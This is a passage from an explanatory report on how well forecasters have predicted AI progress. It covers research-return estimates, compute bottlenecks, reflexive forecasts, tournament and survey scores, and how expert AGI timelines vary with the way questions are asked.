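Nobody knows r well enough to choose between these columns. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed that high after AI took over all the research, and nothing else slowed the work, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

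Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is less sure, because he thinks two kinds of progress both have to be fast enough. AI has to become able to do more of the tasks in AI research, or the tasks left to people will slow the research. It also has to become more efficient, getting more research out of each chip, or the fixed supply of chips will be spread too thin over the new tasks. The returns to each have to be above 1. He estimates 3.45 for the first and 1.07 for the second, but the 95% range for the second is 0.45 to 2.52. When he simulated the model many times with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges, progress accelerated without limit in 49% of runs. That share was 0% in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

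Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating by itself only if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the current gain is about 9% and think it is rising.

Bottlenecks could also make an acceleration short-lived. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a training process with two parts whose computing costs add up. If AI keeps making one part cheaper but can't improve the other, the total cost can never fall below the cost of the second part. If the two parts start out costing the same, AI can at most halve the total cost.

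Experiments may be a bottleneck of this kind, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether extra research labour can make up for a lack of chips. Extra labour hardly helps in a model where experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems. The answer depends heavily on whether that model is right, which can't be determined from the data. Chan and colleagues add that a single training run can take three months or more. Sarma and colleagues describe a view that, because of such limits, AI far beyond human ability could arrive a decade or more after AI that can do all research.

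The pattern of growth can change even if AI does no research. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) compared METR's exponential trend with a model in which each kind of progress eventually levels off. The two projections were similar until early July 2026, after which the exponential kept climbing and the other flattened. A forecaster who chose either in February would have looked right for about five months. After that, the forecast depended on whether there would be another breakthrough as large as models that reason step by step, which no one can predict by fitting a curve to past scores.

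### Forecasts that change the outcome

People who hear a forecast may act on it, and their actions can make it come true or prove it wrong. This effect, called reflexivity, matters more for distant forecasts because people have longer to respond. A forecast about next month's AI models can't do much to change them, but a forecast about 2040 can affect which companies get funding, what students study and what laws governments pass.

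Moore's law is the best-known case in technology. Gordon Moore noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at a steady rate and predicted that this would continue. By 1994 the American semiconductor industry was using his prediction as the baseline for its planning. Sarma and colleagues recount that Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace. The law's success is therefore weaker evidence for long-range forecasting, since an industry spent decades working to make it true. It is still some evidence, because the plan could only work if physics allowed it.

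Forecasts of AGI could affect when it arrives. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may bring AGI closer. Fisher and Severini (2025) write in *Making AI Inevitable* that the belief that AI will inevitably transform society creates pressure to develop it first.

Warnings tend to make the outcomes they predict less likely. Suppose the chance of a serious AI accident is 40% if nobody expects one, and every ten percentage points in a published forecast prompt enough precautions to lower that chance by 7.5 points. A forecast of 40% would then reduce the real chance to 10%, and a forecast of 10% would reduce it to about 33%. Only a forecast of about 23% would still be accurate after people had responded to it. To find that number, the forecaster has to predict how people will respond as well as how AI will develop. If no accident happens, nobody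 can tell whether the warning was wrong or helped prevent one.

### Mistakes that come to light too late

Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, but someone who starts making ten-year forecasts of AI in 2026 will have no results until 2036. Those results will show how well the methods and assumptions of 2026 worked.

A long forecast's accuracy in its early years is only limited evidence of its accuracy later. In the example with six years of history, uncertainty about the growth rate causes 14% of the variance at one year and 62% at ten. Most of the first-year error therefore comes from shocks unrelated to the growth rate, while the error in the estimated growth rate, which will matter most later, is still too small to see. Similarly, the columns in the table for r look almost alike after two years, although they differ greatly after ten.

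Farmer and Lafond did not have to wait for outcomes because they tested a mechanical rule on old data. Human judgment is much harder to test this way, because someone asked today to forecast computing as if it were 1996 already knows what happened.

Slow feedback also leaves more room for bias, because forecasters face few consequences for a biased forecast during the years before results arrive. Farmer and Lafond report that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the US were too low by roughly a factor of three. They list vested interests and a tendency to follow other experts among the possible sources of bias in such forecasts.

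### When the distant statement is the safer one

Some predictions become more likely to be true as their deadline gets later. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening in any year in which it hasn't happened yet. The chance that it first happens in year ten is about 3%, but the chance that it happens within ten years is 40%, and within fifty years 92%. So a person can be confident that the event will happen within fifty years and have almost no idea when.

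The direction of a trend can also be easier to forecast over a long period. Solar modules had been getting about 10% cheaper a year when Farmer and Lafond estimated, from 2013 prices, about a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Their formula gives a 26% chance for 2014, because a single bad year can easily outweigh one year of progress but is unlikely to outweigh seventeen. The price was still much harder to forecast for 2030, with a standard error of a factor of 2.8, than for 2014, with a factor of 1.2.

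Both examples assume that the underlying process continues, and people have wrongly assumed this before. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal mining, predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 1983 the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge made a more careful claim about the Singularity, his term for a point at which technology transforms human life beyond recognition. According to Fisher and Severini, he thought we could be surer that it would happen than of how. That is reasonable to believe, but the claim has no date, so no outcome could show that it was wrong.

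Physical limits make some distant forecasts more reliable. Coal plants turn about a third of the energy in their fuel into electricity. Farmer and Lafond argue that even a spectacular improvement, to two thirds, would only halve the fuel needed. The price of coal has had no long-term trend in 150 years. A forecaster can therefore be fairly sure that coal power won't become a hundred times cheaper by 2100, without knowing anything about the plants of that time.

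Errors also stop growing for quantities that return to an average, such as the growth rates in the long economic records. If half of each year's deviation from the average carries over into the next year, the variance of the error never exceeds 1.33 times its value for a one-year forecast, however distant the date. This holds only while the average itself does not change.

Physical limits apply to AI too, but they still allow large improvements. In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected chips to become at most about a hundred times more cost-efficient within 15 years, partly because of the physics of semiconductors. Better algorithms can get more out of the same chips, so the limit on chips doesn't cap what AI can do with them. Some algorithms are close to their limit. Cunningham and colleagues note that a program already running at 50% of a chip's maximum efficiency can get at most twice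 as fast, but that other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may continue to.

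## How well have forecasters predicted AI progress so far?

Most of the AI forecasts that we can score are less than six years old and were about events one to three years ahead. None is distant by the ten-year standard. But AI changed very fast in those years, so they are a good test of whether forecasters anticipate fast change, and which ones do.

### The 2022 tournament

The largest test took place just before ChatGPT came out. From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasting threats to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change. Some were superforecasters and others were experts on one of the threats. They answered 172 questions, explained their reasoning and could earn money by persuading each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the scores appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's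 *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results on three benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
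|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold-medal standard by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, less than three years after the tournament ended. A year later, several got full marks, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

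The experts gave two to four times as much probability to each result as the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, they would shift the odds towards the experts' view of AI by about 65 to one. But rapid improvement in language models was behind all four, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, and the shift may be only a few to one.

The experts weren't better at forecasting technology in general. They expected more progress than the superforecasters in clean energy too, and there it made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000. Over all 38 questions, the two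 groups were about equally accurate.

Individual participants in both groups failed to beat either of two simple baselines, "no change" and "the current trend continues". But they easily beat a sample of the educated public. A typical member of that sample would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of participants. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical participant's forecasts. There is weak evidence that the median beat "no change", but it didn't beat "the current trend continues".

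The institute thinks the baselines did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. A forecast of "no change" is hard to beat on such questions, but it would have been badly wrong about AI benchmark scores, so the overall result is a poor guide to forecasting AI.

The tournament is best known for its estimates for 2100, which no one can score. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and few people changed their minds during the tournament's four months.

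The organisers hoped that accuracy on the early questions would help show whose long-run estimates to trust, but so far it hasn't. The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This means neither side can cite its short-run record as a reason to believe its figure for 2100. Short-run skill could still help with long-run questions, though. The participants were close together in accuracy, and 38 questions measure accuracy only roughly, which could hide a modest link. The score also mixes questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons.

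The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about these risks. 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

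Superforecasters have underestimated AI progress more than once. In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks from the forecasting platform Hypermind. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the first year's results were far above what most of the forecasters had thought likely. Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated, and that Hypermind's superforecasters underestimated the scores most. By the second year machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low. Their skill at forecasting geopolitics doesn't seem to have carried over to AI benchmarks, even for short-range forecasts.

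### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Forecasts of benchmark scores were much more accurate in a survey by the publication AI Digest. The survey drew 421 respondents and was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (AI Digest, *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 2025). During that time, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best scores on several of the benchmarks in the survey.

These forecasters weren't typical, since most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. The research group Epoch AI compared the forecasters' median predictions with the results. The starting scores in the table are from after o3's announcement. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches human experts.

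| Benchmark | Start | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts were closer than a guess of "no change" on all five benchmarks, though only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified, where they missed by 7 points and "no change" would have missed by 9. The worst miss was on Cybench. Epoch AI read the reasons a few dozen forecasters gave and found that some had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny, so their error was partly about how companies behave.

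People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the next year's benchmark scores about as well as people who expected them later, so the scores didn't show which group was right about the next decade. The tournament's result for 2100 was similar.

The survey's results were more mixed on money, public opinion and danger. The median respondent expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Some of the error arose because the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the correct figure was $6.4 billion. But many respondents also underestimated growth. They expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure, while it actually grew by a factor of 4.8.

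Eight people who answered the same question in Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* made a similar error to AI Digest's readers, forecasting $16.3 billion.

Respondents overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, but the figure was about 0.6%, up from roughly 0.4% a year earlier, so a forecast of no change would have been more accurate.

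Survey respondents estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise the official risk ratings of its models. They gave 60% for hacking, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and only 30% for help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. A question about persuasion was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

### Biology in a test and in a laboratory

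Experts in biology have also underestimated AI progress. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most of them thought it would happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, o3 scored 43.8% on the test, while virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

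The timing matters because the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI reached this level on the test. A government that relied on the experts' dates would have planned for this fivefold rise in the 2030s, although by the experts' own reasoning it had already happened.

But a second study suggests their reasoning about the risk was also wrong, in the opposite direction. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. It let some of them use AI models as well as the internet, and removed the biosecurity safeguards from some of those models.

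In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a wet lab study of novices. The median forecast was that 12% of the novices with only the internet would complete all three core tasks, and 27% of those who also had AI. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, so AI gave no detectable help.

Superforecasters came closest, with forecasts of 8% and 16%. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, although there were only 17 of them and the differences between groups are uncertain. People had underestimated how well AI would do on a virology test and overestimated how much it would help a beginner in the laboratory. The two errors are compatible, because answering questions about an experiment is different from helping someone carry it out.

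### The LEAP panel and the mathematics of 2026

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people for new forecasts every month. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of leading AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. For many quantities, panellists give a median and a range, and they write down their reasons.

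The experts disagree a lot. About half of the variation in their forecasts comes from differences between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Most expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do.

Some of their forecasts already look too low. In 2025 the median expert thought that AI would score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, but it had reached 94% by September 2026. The panel's forecast of a 3.4-hour task time horizon at the end of 2026 may also be too low. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the best model's time horizon was an hour and a half when the survey opened, and that METR had measured another model's at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

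The panel's best-known forecast is about the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematical problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. In August and September 2025, when only one had a recognised solution, 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve another. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median estimates of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% for 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

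A year later, in September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

Yet the forecast for 2027 will probably score well. LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute recognizes the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. A solution published in late 2026 therefore can't count before late 2028. The one earlier prize came more than seven years after publication, and with a similar delay the solution wouldn't count until 2033. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland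 explains that this rule led him to give only 2% for 2027, compared with 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

An expert who said 10% for 2027 will probably get a Brier score of 0.01, even though the expert may have been badly wrong about AI and mathematics. The 20% forecast for 2030 will score 0.64 if the Clay Institute acts in time and 0.04 if it doesn't.

We can learn more from the experts' written reasons than from their eventual scores. Some experts gave low numbers because of the two-year rule, and they were right about that. Others argued that current AI couldn't do creative mathematics, or that solving a Millennium problem would need a new kind of system. The results of 2026 are strong evidence against those arguments.

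More than 1,000 AI researchers with papers at top conferences, surveyed in December 2024, were even further off. Their median date for AI solving an open problem of this kind was about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Todd, a LEAP panellist, had given a 7% chance of a Millennium solution by the end of 2027. He says he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

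The proof of the Riemann hypothesis surprised people even after Navier-Stokes. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Metaculus forecast for a proof was in the 2040s in July and about 2035 just before the announcement. He points out that many Metaculus users don't update their forecasts, so the displayed date mixes current opinions with old ones. He thinks an up-to-date forecast would have been somewhat earlier than 2035, but nowhere near 2026. Claude did no better, putting the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05%.

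Within about a week, the chance implied by a prediction market that someone would resolve another Millennium problem, P versus NP, before 2028 had risen from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, though he thinks 5% was already too low and has no strong opinion on the new price for 2028. He thinks the market's 16% chance of a verified solution within 37 days is too high, and its odds for 2029, 2030 and 2035 are too low.

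### Predictions that came too early

By contrast, the heads of AI companies have often predicted progress too early. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *Yes AI continues to make rapid progress* calls this definitively false and puts the real share at around 40% of all code, and at 20% to 25% of code that goes into use. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts both predictions as misses.

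Only one of the five settled forecasts on that site, the one about the olympiad gold medal, came true. But the site covers the most publicized predictions, and five are far too few to estimate a success rate. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 44 statements, six of them by Musk, including his prediction of a million robotaxis by 2020. Because it includes only misses, it can't show how often anyone was right.

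Todd judges the company leaders less harshly. In his scorecard for the 18 months to October 2026, they were the main group to overestimate progress, and only slightly. He suggests that someone who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done quite well. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts fell in between.

These verdicts differ partly because they rest on different ways of scoring predictions. On a list of deadlines, a prediction that comes true a year late is a miss, but it may still be closer to the actual date than a forecast of 2054. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, perhaps within a year and a half. Reporters later identified the problem as Navier-Stokes. OpenAI, rather than DeepMind, solved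 it about two months after that period ended. Many LEAP experts with low forecasts had dismissed such statements or not mentioned them, whereas Mayland gave this one more weight than anything else.

Company leaders can see unreleased models, so they may know more than outsiders about the next year. But they also have a reason to exaggerate, because they gain from attracting investors and staff. Todd's rule can't yet be applied to their most important claim, that AI will match or surpass people between 2026 and 2029.

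Enthusiasts outside the companies have been too early as well. *2025 in AI predictions* records a 60% forecast that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, and an offer to bet up to $100,000 on a form of AGI by the end of that year. The best-known fast scenario, *AI 2027*, published in spring 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was about 65% as fast as in their own scenario, and later raised that estimate to about 75%. Yet even *AI 2027*'s revenue forecast was too low. It put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

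Forecasters have a much longer history of predicting human-level AI too early. Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two founders of the field, both made predictions in its first decades that did not come true on time. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed many such predictions and found that the experts contradicted each other. The experts' dates were also much like those given by non-experts and those in earlier predictions that had failed.

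### Do the errors lean one way?

Since 2021, forecasts of test scores, mathematics and revenue have mostly been too low. Todd offers two explanations, drawn from his own mistakes. After AI progress sped up in 2024, he often forecast a result halfway between the old and new trends, but the new trend continued. He also misjudged low scores. On a benchmark where scores rise steadily on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% takes as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a tiny gain can signal a large one to come.

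Many of these low forecasts were wrong for the same reason, so they aren't separate evidence. Models that reason step by step improved results in mathematics, programming and science at about the same time, and better models brought in more revenue. Forecasters who didn't foresee that one development got dozens of questions wrong.

Forecasters did not underestimate AI progress in every period. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a school essay or folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed these forecasts after ChatGPT's release and judged them "just right" overall. Moving every forecast a few years earlier would have improved most of those made in 2022 but worsened most of those made in the 1960s. We don't know which of these sets of forecasts the ones for 2050 will resemble.

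Overconfidence is a more consistent fault. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) asked readers for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and far apart that at most half of them could be right, whatever happened. Because this result doesn't depend on how AI turns out, a single lucky or unlucky period can't explain it. He found the same overconfidence across all his questions.

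### Are capabilities easier to predict than social effects?

The main example in Nardo's *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026) is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. He correctly predicted that chatbots would write out their reasoning and then act as agents, and he was about right on the size of the largest training run in 2024. But he also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological zones, and neither happened as he described. *AI 2027* similarly predicted that China would merge its AI efforts by mid-2026, but Chinese companies still compete with each other.

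Nardo's explanation is that capabilities, unlike politics, follow trends that one can extend on a graph. That seems plausible, but her example is a weak test of it. People still read Kokotajlo's essay because its technical forecasts came true, and we would need to compare it with the forgotten essays from 2021 to know how unusual its accuracy was.

The scored forecasts only partly support her. Respondents to the AI Digest survey did better on benchmarks than on revenue or public concern. But forecasters in the 2022 tournament were badly wrong about benchmarks, and the Riemann hypothesis question was purely about capability. Forecasters also kept underestimating revenue, which is an effect, even though it had a clear trend. In one LEAP forecast, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100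 billion by July.

Forecasters' errors differ more clearly in type than in size. They have tended to underestimate AI's performance on tests and overestimate its effects where these depend on other people changing what they do, such as novices in a laboratory or voters deciding what worries them. Revenue is the main exception, perhaps because a company can start paying for AI long before it reorganises its work.

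Forecasters have hardly any track record on AI's largest effects. Todd says that he and most other forecasters expected no big change in GDP or employment by now, and they were right. But anyone who simply assumed that nothing would change would also have been right, so this success doesn't show that any of them can predict when a change will come.

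## What do expert estimates for 2040 to 2100 tell us?

Researchers can test experts' forecasts for 2060 or 2100 before the outcomes are known by checking whether the experts answer consistently. If experts give very different dates for nearly the same event depending on how they are asked, at least some of those dates are wrong. In surveys about advanced AI, the way researchers ask for a forecast, called elicitation, can shift the answer by decades.

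### Every task and every job

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest surveys of AI researchers. In October 2023, 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI venues responded, about 15% of those contacted. The survey team randomly assigned respondents to different questions. Some forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast when full automation of labour would be feasible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The team told both groups to consider what machines could do and ignore whether anyone would use them.

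The table shows the year in which the average of the respondents' probabilities reached 50%, for this survey and two earlier ones.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. The date forecast for occupations should therefore be at most slightly later than the date for tasks, but in all three surveys it was more than 60 years later.

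Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. Only the people asked about tasks were asked to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but that could explain a 69-year gap only if respondents thought such a disruption quite likely. The preceding questions may have mattered more. Before forecasting full automation, respondents forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing such a job makes it easier to think of obstacles than considering "every task" does.

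The survey also produced a third, indirect estimate, based on how much of the distance to human-level ability respondents said their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If each area continued at its past pace, the median area would reach that level in 19 years. This is close to the 24 years respondents gave for every task and far from the 93 years they gave for every occupation.

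The earlier date gets most of the attention. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, looked at 20 articles that cited the survey. Seven reported at least one of the two dates, and six of those gave only the date for tasks and left out the later date, 2116.

### Asking for a year or a probability

Half the respondents named the years by which they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, which for the task question were 10, 20 and 40 years away. People who named years gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while people who gave probabilities gave it a 50% chance of arriving within 34.

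Adamczewski lists the raw answers, which show the same thing. The median respondent asked to name a year expected a 50% chance within 20 years. The median respondent asked for a probability gave only 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. The researchers were split at random between the two questions, so differences in what they knew about AI can't explain the gap.

The cause of this effect is unclear. People may take the dates they are given as a hint about what is reasonable, or they may be reluctant to write a high probability next to a nearby date. The effect has gone in the same direction in all three surveys. The published year of 2047 combines the two sets of answers, so it is a compromise between two incompatible forecasts.

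For small probabilities, the effect can be much larger. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by the organisers of the 2022 tournament in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI in two ways. Those who saw the odds of some other very unlikely events gave answers nearly a million times lower than the others did.

AI researchers' own estimates of catastrophe look steadier. In a 2023 survey, they answered four differently worded questions about human extinction or something comparably bad, and each median was 5% or 10%. But people may write 5% to mean "unlikely, though I wouldn't rule it out". *FAQ* (Grace, 2025), a defence of the survey's methods, reports that respondents who had thought only a little, or hardly at all, about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence for Grace's claim that worried researchers hadn't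 skewed the sample, but it also means that people can arrive at 5% without thinking much about the question.

### Turning the answers into a curve

Each respondent gave only three points, such as a 10% chance by 2033, 50% by 2043 and 90% by 2073. To get a probability for every year, analysts have to fit a curve to each respondent's points and then combine the curves.

The first step matters little. Grace and colleagues used curves with two adjustable parameters, which usually can't pass through three points exactly. Some fits were poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the curves with ones that match every point, and the combined result barely changed.

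The choice of average matters much more. Suppose five people give 1%, 2%, 5%, 90% and 95% for full automation by 2080. The mean is 39% and the median is 5%, but neither shows that the group is split in two. Adamczewski found a similar split in the real answers about occupations for 2080 and 2100, with one large cluster of respondents near zero and another near certainty. So an average of 50% doesn't mean that the typical researcher thinks the chance is even.

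He also merged the two questions, because he thinks they ask about the same thing, and took the median. The table compares his result with that of the original method. His recalculation for occupations gives 2110 instead of the published 2116.

| Question and average | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
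| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The mean gives the year 2843 because a substantial minority of respondents gave full automation a low chance however distant the date, which keeps the mean low for centuries. The median is not affected by how extreme their estimates are. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the better choice, and he recommends quoting the 20% and 80% dates rather than a single year. Even those two dates leave out most of the disagreement. For automation by 2048, the middle half of respondents' estimates ranged from a 1% chance to a 60% chance.

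### The LEAP panel in spring 2026

The researchers answered the 2023 survey less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Grace's team ran another edition in 2024, and Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon. As of May 2026, AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, had not posted them on its blog.

The LEAP panel gave more recent answers in April and May 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The panel used the strict definition described earlier, which compares AI with professionals at the 90th percentile. The median expert said 80%. If that happens, the median expert's central estimate for the date is 2050, with a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2039 and a three-in-four chance that it comes by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a central estimate of 2047.

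The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which they give an 80% chance. Multiplying the chance for each date by 80% gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. It reaches 50% in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because the 80% and the dates are separate medians and may come from different people.

The definition also varies somewhat. A footnote to the institute's own summary describes AGI as AI that outperforms the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a much higher standard than outperforming the 90th percentile.

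Other forecasters expect much more progress, and much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, the one who expected it soonest had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. They moved their forecasts earlier because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

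Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 exists because the forecasts have different targets, and doing AI research requires less than doing every office job. The LEAP experts also answered months before METR's estimate came out. But someone who expects AI to take over AI research next year would usually expect it to take over other office jobs well before 2050, so the two groups must also disagree about how AI progress works.

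### How far the panel moved in nine months

LEAP has asked one question about distant outcomes, in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. Panellists gave the probability that AI's effect by 2040 would fall at each level of the Technological Richter Scale, which Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for changes on the scale of the rise of humans.

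Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who thought level 8 was most likely rose from 38% to 53%. The combined chance that experts gave levels 9 and 10 hardly changed, from 32% in the first wave, according to Murphy and colleagues, to 35% in the spring.

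Individual forecasts changed more than these averages suggest. In less than a year, about 15% of participants raised their forecast for 2040 by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level, so most of these revisions cancelled out. The revisions were very large, since one level is the difference between electricity and agriculture. Some of these participants probably had good reasons, but others may just have been unable to reproduce their earlier answer. Asking the same people again after a week, before any real news, would show how much of the movement is noise.

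### Uncertainty and disagreement

A panel's forecasts can be spread out because each expert is unsure or because the experts disagree. Murphy and colleagues separated the two, using a standard result:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between experts' central forecasts

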